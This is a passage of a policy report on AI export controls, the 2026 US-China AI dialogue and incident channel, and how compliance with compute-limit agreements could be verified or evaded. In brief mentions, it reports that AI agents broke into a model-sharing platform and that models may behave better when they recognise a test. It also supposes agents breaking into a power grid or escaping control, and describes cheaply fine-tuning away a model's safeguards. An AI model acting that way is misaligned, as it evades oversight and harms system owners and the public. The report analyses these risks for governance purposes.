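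The nuclear evidence suggested that help with the fuel cycle carries more risk than a power station running on imported fuel. Selling chips is more like helping with the fuel cycle, because the buyer can train whatever it likes with them. Selling access to a model in a foreign data centre is more like supplying the power station. The American exemption for its own companies is a compromise, which lets them build data centres in Brazil or Malaysia while an American owner keeps control of the chips. The host country, however, gets less independence than it may have wanted.

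### Dependence and the case against restriction

Clare and colleagues warn that leading countries could use recipients' dependence to influence them, and add that a leading country might consider this an advantage. A government that runs its tax system on a foreign model may hesitate to vote against the supplier's country at the United Nations, even if nobody threatens it.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, regards open-weight models as one of the few ways for poorer countries to reduce their dependence on foreign AI companies. A country without large data centres cannot train a leading model, but it can adapt a published one to its own languages and laws and keep its citizens' data at home. It still relies on a foreign company to publish the next version.

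He argues more broadly that restriction can make AI less safe. People who cannot get a model or chip legally may smuggle it, use it in secret, or turn to a supplier with weaker rules. Their activity is then hidden from those who might notice misuse. He cites a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025, which had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

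This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions do more harm than good. The smuggled chips were worth well under one percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales over the same months, although other networks may have gone undetected. The survey asked about office workers and a banned chatbot, which is a poor guide to how governments or criminals would behave. DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against chip controls than it first appears, because the company said it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits.

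Gomes also argues that keeping weights secret does not address the real weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than 20 cents by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's paid customisation service. But OpenAI could screen the examples customers submit or withdraw the service, whereas a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

Gomes's argument is more persuasive when applied to restrictions that offer no alternative. A government or company that can rent a capable model at a fair price, in a data centre whose operator watches for misuse, has less reason to look for an unsupervised one. Gomes accepts that supervised rental would not stop people who are determined to avoid oversight. He would rather keep weights open and build safeguards into the chips that run them, but those safeguards would not cover the millions of chips already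 in use.

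## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China, which would both have to support any common conditions on AI exports, began regular talks on AI in 2026. By early December they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. American officials also described a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. The two countries had not agreed to any limit on developing AI.

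American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but never held a second round of talks. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From New York to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for a summit in Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

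Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published a fact sheet with two modest results. The countries had established a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

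*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American terms with those published by China's State Council, which are almost the same. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI", because President Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people, but the White House uses it to mean AI in general, so a "super intelligence incident" could involve an ordinary coding agent.

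The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also expected each country to use a direct channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

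Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. They expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the evidence for this is thin. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention guardrails. Neither government is known to have published any specific safeguards the leaders may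 have agreed on.

The military pledge is better documented, though only by the American side. Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November, which Reuters covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published by AsiaOne. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched unless a human is involved.

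These are different commitments. Suppose a general orders an attack by a hundred drones that choose their own targets. A human launched the operation, so the attack satisfies Bessent's last version, but each drone's strike could violate his first. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean approving each strike, being able to call one off, or having written the drones' instructions a month earlier.

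China's account of the meeting mentions Xi's general wish for human control but not the military pledge. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Because the pledge limits how armies use AI, as Vaynman and Volpe recommended, outsiders might learn of a violation only after an attack, if at all.

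It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. In September the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one "in November". Yonhap took the White House's wording to mean the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders discussed AI there, and Washington may count that as the session. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of officials, and the leaders had little time to compare methods of testing models in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

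### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking another's accident for an attack. If an AI agent developed by an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Chinese officials might suspect the American government. A quick warning could calm them and help them stop the agent.

Governments negotiated a similar system after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Their 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers four things that an AI channel would also need.

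| Need | Nuclear accident convention | Public terms of the US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for alerts | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models, with no definition |
| Named staff | Each country names a contact point that is available at all times | No named office or officials |
| A duty to reply | The reporting country must answer questions promptly, as far as is practicable | None announced |
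| Protection of secrets | A country may supply information in confidence | None announced |

In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Bessent's November speech did little to settle either point. The threshold for sending a warning matters because AI models misbehave in small ways all the time. An important warning may get lost among trivial ones if the threshold is too low, while officials may spend the first crucial hours arguing about whether to send one if it is too high.

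A duty to reply matters because China has refused calls during a crisis. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

A warning also has to be believable, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30 percent chance that the break-in was deliberate. Suppose also that the United States reports every accident, and passes off half of its attacks as accidents. After an alert, the chance of an attack falls to

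(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18 percent

If no alert comes, the officials can be sure it was an attack. The channel is therefore informative even when it is silent.

But a government can only report accidents it knows about. If American companies miss or conceal 40 percent of them, the chance of an attack is 26 percent after an alert and 35 percent without one, both close to the officials' initial estimate of 30 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a channel between two governments is of little use unless companies quickly report incidents to their own governments. Neither government has explained how its companies' reports would feed into the channel.

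Technical details would make a warning more convincing, because an attacker would not want to reveal which servers the agent was using or how to shut it down. But the same details could expose a weakness in the model or the methods of the company that built it, so the conflict between detection and disclosure also applies to the channel.

Another weakness is that the channel is tied to the trade talks. Bessent and He negotiate on both tariffs and AI, and the current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks broke down, the AI contacts could stop too, when the two governments trusted each other least. A permanently staffed office with no role in trade would be more dependable.

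### Warnings without limits

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A country could send every required alert and still train models as fast as it liked. Exchanging testing methods does not oblige anyone to use them or to hold back a model that fails.

Warnings are also much easier to agree on than limits on AI development, which would require both countries to hold back. Both gain from avoiding an unintended crisis, and neither gives up its position in the AI race by sending a warning.

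A channel may still help prepare for limits, because officials who use it have to agree on what counts as dangerous and get to know each other. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that it could set a precedent for other countries. But limits may take years to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

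### The argument over slowing down

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up. When he agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind. But on 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). After the summit, Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

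China's stated aims are human control of AI and wider access to it. Both are popular with developing countries, and China would give up relatively little by pursuing them. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a shared limit on the largest training runs would probably restrict American companies more, while wider access would bring Chinese companies more customers. Xi's concern about safety may still be sincere, but his statement in Shenzhen did not commit Chinese developers to anything specific.

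Some employees of AI companies want governments to go further. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Governments would need such tools before they could agree on how fast development should go.

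In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading American developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

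David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small rivals. But the objection concerns Amodei's motives and who would bear the costs, and doesn't address whether waiting would make AI safer.

Competition with China is the more serious difficulty. If American developers lead by six months, each wait delays them by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers never wait, two waits would use up the lead. The actual delay might be shorter, since other work could continue during the wait, and waiting might prevent an accident that would do far more harm than the delay. Still, a long series of waits would be much easier to sustain if China also waited, and nothing in the 2026 talks commits it to do so.

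### The United Nations and China's alternative

Every country can take part in the United Nations' work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on AI's risks and benefits but does not recommend policies. Governments, companies and other groups discuss policy at the dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI or can impose rules.

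The United States objected even to this panel, which American diplomats called an overreach of the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a major topic at the UN that September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. But the Trump administration has preferred to deal directly with Beijing.

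China supports the UN's role and has proposed its own body. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products with developing countries. The organisation could help developing countries get models and training. It would also give China influence over technical standards and help it promote its companies, much as the United States promotes its own through export packages.

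Most other governments want some of what the United States and China already have, including computing power, trained people, models that work in their languages, and a say in the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Divided equally among 100 countries, the fund would give each $30 million. That would buy 1,000 advanced chips at about $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. A country could use those chips to run and adapt existing models, but not to train a leading one.

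These countries also have an interest in the incident channel, although they are not part of it. An American or Chinese agent that escaped its developer's control could end up on servers in Brazil or Kenya, and neither the US nor China has promised to warn them.

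## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, while revealing as little as possible about its own models. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), it helps in checking compliance to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do.

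### Each promise needs different evidence

| Promise | Useful evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No country spends more than an agreed total of compute on training | Chip counts, power use, and records of what each data centre ran | Undeclared chips, or training recorded as something else |
| Nobody trains a model with more than a fixed number of calculations | The same records, plus evidence of which runs contributed to which model | A large run split into several smaller ones |
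| Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release | Results from independent testers, and proof that they tested the model the company released | Abilities the tests did not bring out, and models the company uses only internally |
| Developers protect model weights from theft | Security audits, practice break-ins, limits on outgoing data | A theft that nobody noticed |

Testers can find a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that a model lacks one, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, argues that behavioural tests alone cannot verify the safety claims regulators now ask for, and that evaluators also need evidence from inside the model. Compute is a cruder indicator of danger, but it is easier to measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the longer report that MIRI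 summarised, uses compute limits as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

A model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this may make stealing them easier to detect than stealing smaller files. If a data centre could send out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to remove 1 terabyte. But a country that shows its rival how it protects its weights may help the rival steal them.

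*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to checking such promises, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe published the paper on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Oversight by people

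Auditors and inspectors can read a developer's records, interview its staff, repeat its safety tests and visit its data centres. They need no new technology, and they can ask about things no instrument measures, such as why a company ignored a warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

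At a data centre, inspectors would count the servers, compare serial numbers with sales records, and check seals and cameras. Operators could keep model weights, customer data and software out of sight through managed access, which chemical companies already use to protect trade secrets during inspections.

A party that cheats might show inspectors a weaker model or move the work elsewhere before they arrive. Oversight therefore depends on surprise visits and on employees willing to report wrongdoing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes whistleblower protection, among other mechanisms, and warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

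Oversight is the most mature approach within a country but hardly exists between rivals. Evaluators chosen by an American company would not reassure Beijing. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which discusses how an AI treaty might work in China, points out that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law. It suggests nuclear inspections as a precedent, since the IAEA already works in China alongside the national authorities. The precedent is useful but limited, because China, as a nuclear-weapon state, chooses which facilities to open to inspectors.

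### Proofs that protect secrets

Cryptography can sometimes verify a claim without exposing the data behind it. An April 2026 article in Lawfare explains that a developer could run an agreed program on its private data and give a rival the result, along with evidence that the right program had run on the right data. The program might add up the calculations in a training log and report only whether the total was below the limit.

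The developer would first have to publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone altered it afterwards. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes similar tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that developers need not be the only ones holding these records.

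Inspectors could check a frontier training run by re-running samples of it, since a cryptographic proof covering every step would take far too much computing today. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data used in each interval. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, and see whether they arrived at the copy saved at its end. They could do this on an isolated computer in the developer's building, so that the data never left.

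If a fraction f of the intervals is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a developer divides its log into 10,000 intervals and has invented 5 percent of them to hide time spent training a secret model. Inspectors who re-ran 60 intervals chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false interval, using 0.6 percent of the original run's compute. If only 1 percent were false, they would need about 300 samples for the same chance.

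Inspectors who re-run a developer's logged computations have to tolerate small mismatches, because chips that add numbers in a different order get slightly different results. A developer might try to hide cheating within that tolerance. The bigger weakness is that re-running a log cannot reveal work the developer left out of it. Engineers have not yet tested these methods against a government determined to defeat them.

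### Chips, power and networks

Infrastructure checks track computing equipment rather than AI models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on controlling chips at monitored sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre because so few companies can make the chips. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and just three companies make the high-speed memory the chips need.

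Chips already in use are harder to find. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings that housed only 15 percent, though it searched only for large sites. Watching only the best-known developers would not be enough, because the five with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

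A chip can help to prove its own location. A computer at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without extracting the key and installing it in another device. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, and focus on those that could be working within about a year. They wrote with American export controls in mind, but say the same checks could support an international agreement.

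Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. They can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run around 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may miss smaller ones, because they look much like other buildings. Electricity records could help, but a violator could put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

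Once inspectors know of a site, they can install instruments there, such as network taps, which measure the data passing between servers. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate customers' questions, so inspectors may be able to tell the two apart without reading the data. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, because much of the work is producing answers, as it is when serving customers.

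Inspectors could also use a technique called proof of secure erasure to check that a server is not hiding a model in its memory. They would fill the memory with random data and ask for it back, and the server could return it all only if it had overwritten everything else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this technique alongside network taps and power monitors, and recommends that the two sides define a narrow set of claims to check and keep weights, training data and customer data private.

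The most ambitious devices would be built into the chip. One design would make a chip stop after a set number of calculations unless it received a new licence. Another would let chips connect only in groups too small for a large training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledges that the hardware changes are not ready. Each country would also worry that a device its rival had designed contained a hidden switch.

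### Counting chips for one training run

A run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. That could mean the 29,000 chips for 100 days calculated earlier, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The limit also has to specify how precise the calculations are, because the same chip can do about twice as many a second with less precise numbers.

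| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate power | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | 495 years |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 50 years |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 5 years |
| 10²² | 3 | 3 kilowatts | 18 days |

A single site running 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days would be nearly three times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. If a developer split the chips equally among three sites, each would draw slightly less than 10 megawatts, which is below that minimum. The sites would still have to exchange updates to the model, so inspectors would need to watch the connections between data centres as well as the buildings. Some training methods are somewhat less efficient but exchange updates less often, which would make the traffic harder to notice.

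The developer could also split the run over time. It could stop after 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, register the result as a finished model, and later train it for another 9 × 10²⁵ under a new name. Neither run would exceed the limit. The limit would therefore have to apply to the total calculations used to train a model across all runs, and inspectors would need fingerprints of the weights to check whether one run started from the final weights of another.

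A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Current rules often fail to count the compute used for this kind of work, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, so leaving out the rest mattered less.

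Undeclared chips are the hardest case. Suppose a company openly trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, then smuggles the weights to a secret site with 2,900 chips. Training it there for another 200 days would add 2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the 10²⁶ limit, but the declared site's logs would all be genuine. Doing all 10²⁶ calculations in secret within 100 days would take only about 0.14 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, if they were all as fast as an H100.

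Measurement errors matter at declared sites too, much as they do at a large plutonium plant. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations a year. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the unaccounted-for 1 percent would be 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is well below a limit of 10²⁶ but 13 times a limit of 10²⁴.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.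 McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left that incident outside regulation.

Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵, which the European Union already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is unusually efficient. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, so regulators would have many more models to examine.

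*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The number of H100s needed to train it in 100 days would fall from 29,000 to 4,800 and then to 800. Within a year, the data centre required would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Lowering an agreement's compute threshold would keep equally capable models within the rules, but smaller training runs would then count as violations, and these are easier to hide.

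In *backslashN's Shortform* on the internet forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and that newer methods might reduce this to 10²⁶. He argued that what matters for an agreement is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He is right, but nobody knows that amount in advance, and it will also fall.

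Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the threshold. The experts would run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. Two rival governments might take longer to agree on a change, so their agreement could specify automatic reductions that apply unless both vote to stop them.

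Another option is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures. He pointed out that loss does not measure what a model learns in later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which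 has its own safety risks.

A company could also manipulate the score. A model's loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to anything in the test, so a highly capable model that never used the letter Z would get the worst possible score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use this example to argue that auditors would have to read the training code and data. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods they were not allowed to use, and that progress could be very fast if the limit ended or someone stole those methods. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

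### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose the most demanding design. They think that AI much smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction, so their agreement would stop progress towards it until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades.

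| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would defeat the checks | Restricted |
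| Using existing models | Allowed |

These limits are far below the amount of computation used to train current models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so nobody would be allowed to train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained within the limits more capable over time.

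The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other countries. Members would find existing chips, track new ones, and move them to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The United States and China could also use their own intelligence services to check each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want every country to join, and propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives, with sanctions if those fail.

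### Intrusion, hidden chips and enforcement

Permanent inspectors in every large data centre could learn about military projects, customers and unreleased methods. Scher and colleagues concede that checks might leak sensitive information, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on chips will later reduce the need for inspections. A government that shares their fear of a race might accept the risk of leaks, but one that sees AI mainly as a source of military advantage probably would not. Such a government would need the tamper-resistant devices, which are among the least mature verification tools.

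To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They argue that this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The argument is weaker at their own limit, because a run of 10²⁴ calculations needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, those chips would cost about $9 million, and a cheat could divide them among 19 sites of no more than 16. Each site would draw about as much power as two home electric-car chargers.

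Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. They expect that inspectors could control the chips at monitored sites, by cutting off the power if necessary, and track new chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. If inspectors could track new chips, they would have to search only for those that owners had hidden before the agreement began. Those chips would eventually wear out, but they might last for years.

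The restrictions on research are even harder to check, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues include these restrictions because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. They would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such limits and warns that studies like it could also help people evade them.

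Members could enforce the agreement with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project if these measures failed. That might stop a small country, but nobody can impose such penalties on the United States or China without serious harm to itself. Each of those two would have to rely mainly on threatening to resume its own training if the other cheated. The threat would deter cheating only if the cheater expected to be discovered while the other side could still catch up. Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They want the text ready in case that changes, and propose introducing the agreement in stages.

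### Research that rivals could share

Rivals can cooperate more safely on some kinds of AI safety research than on others. A method for making models follow instructions reliably may also make them more useful to an army, and detailed work on a model's weaknesses may show how to attack it. Verification methods and common procedures for testing models reveal less, and both sides need to trust them before an agreement can rely on them.

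In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. Scientists from the United States and China could run a similar experiment with a small AI model that neither country considers secret. Each side could train it with a few hidden violations and test how many the other could find by re-running samples of the training or monitoring power use. They could also publish the designs of network taps and build them in pairs. An inspector would choose one of each pair to install, and the host would take the other apart to look for hidden functions.

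IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would not commit either government to a limit, but it would let them adopt one sooner if both later wanted to.

### Checks that could start now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Governments can begin now with those that need none, by searching for large data centres with satellites, tracing chip sales and estimating who owns how much compute. An early count of chips would be especially useful because any that disappear before an agreement starts are difficult to find later.

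Domestic checks could also begin without a treaty. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law lets government bodies examine developers' claims about risk. Companies can also admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Chipmakers and cloud companies could keep registers of chips and their locations, which random visits could confirm. These measures would give a government better information about its own companies, which it would need before making a believable promise to other countries.

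Checks on how owners use their chips will take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Some agreements would work with existing hardware, while others would require large investments in new equipment. The most ambitious plans call for secure chips, full cryptographic proofs and restrictions on research, none of which are ready for an agreement between rivals.

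## What the cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

Countries have managed dual-use technologies in very different ways, with very different results.

| Case | Type of problem | What members gained | What outsiders lost | How compliance was checked | Response to breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Weakest link | Vaccine, expert help | Nothing | House-to-house searches | More searching | Eradicated |
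| Oral polio vaccine | Coordination, then weakest link | Injected vaccine, money | Supplies of the old vaccine | Clinic visits, sewage tests | Vaccination campaigns, often late | Change made, but outbreaks grew |
| Nuclear weapons | Mutual restraint | Civilian nuclear technology | Most nuclear imports | Accounting, inspections | Sanctions, sometimes force | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Chemical weapons | Mutual restraint | Open chemical trade, help if attacked | Trade in listed chemicals | Inspections of declared plants | Lost voting rights, air strikes | Declared stocks destroyed |
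| Biological weapons | Mutual restraint | Rivals' promise to abstain | Nothing | Voluntary reports | Private diplomatic pressure | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Aggregate effort | Money for substitutes | Trade in the chemicals | National reports, air samples | New deadlines, export limits | 99.5 percent phased out |
| Pandemic flu viruses | Exchange of samples for vaccines | A promised share of vaccine | Samples, for companies that refuse terms | Contracts | Arbitration, in some contracts | Untested in a pandemic |

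Smallpox and ozone had the best results. In both cases, most countries gained by taking part once others did, and richer countries helped those that needed money or equipment. Inspections do not explain why these two cases went better, because the ozone treaty has no inspectors, and the nuclear inspectors who caught North Korea could not stop it. But seven cases that differ in almost every respect cannot show which feature mattered most, and people study them partly because they are famous.

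### What 224 studies of treaties found

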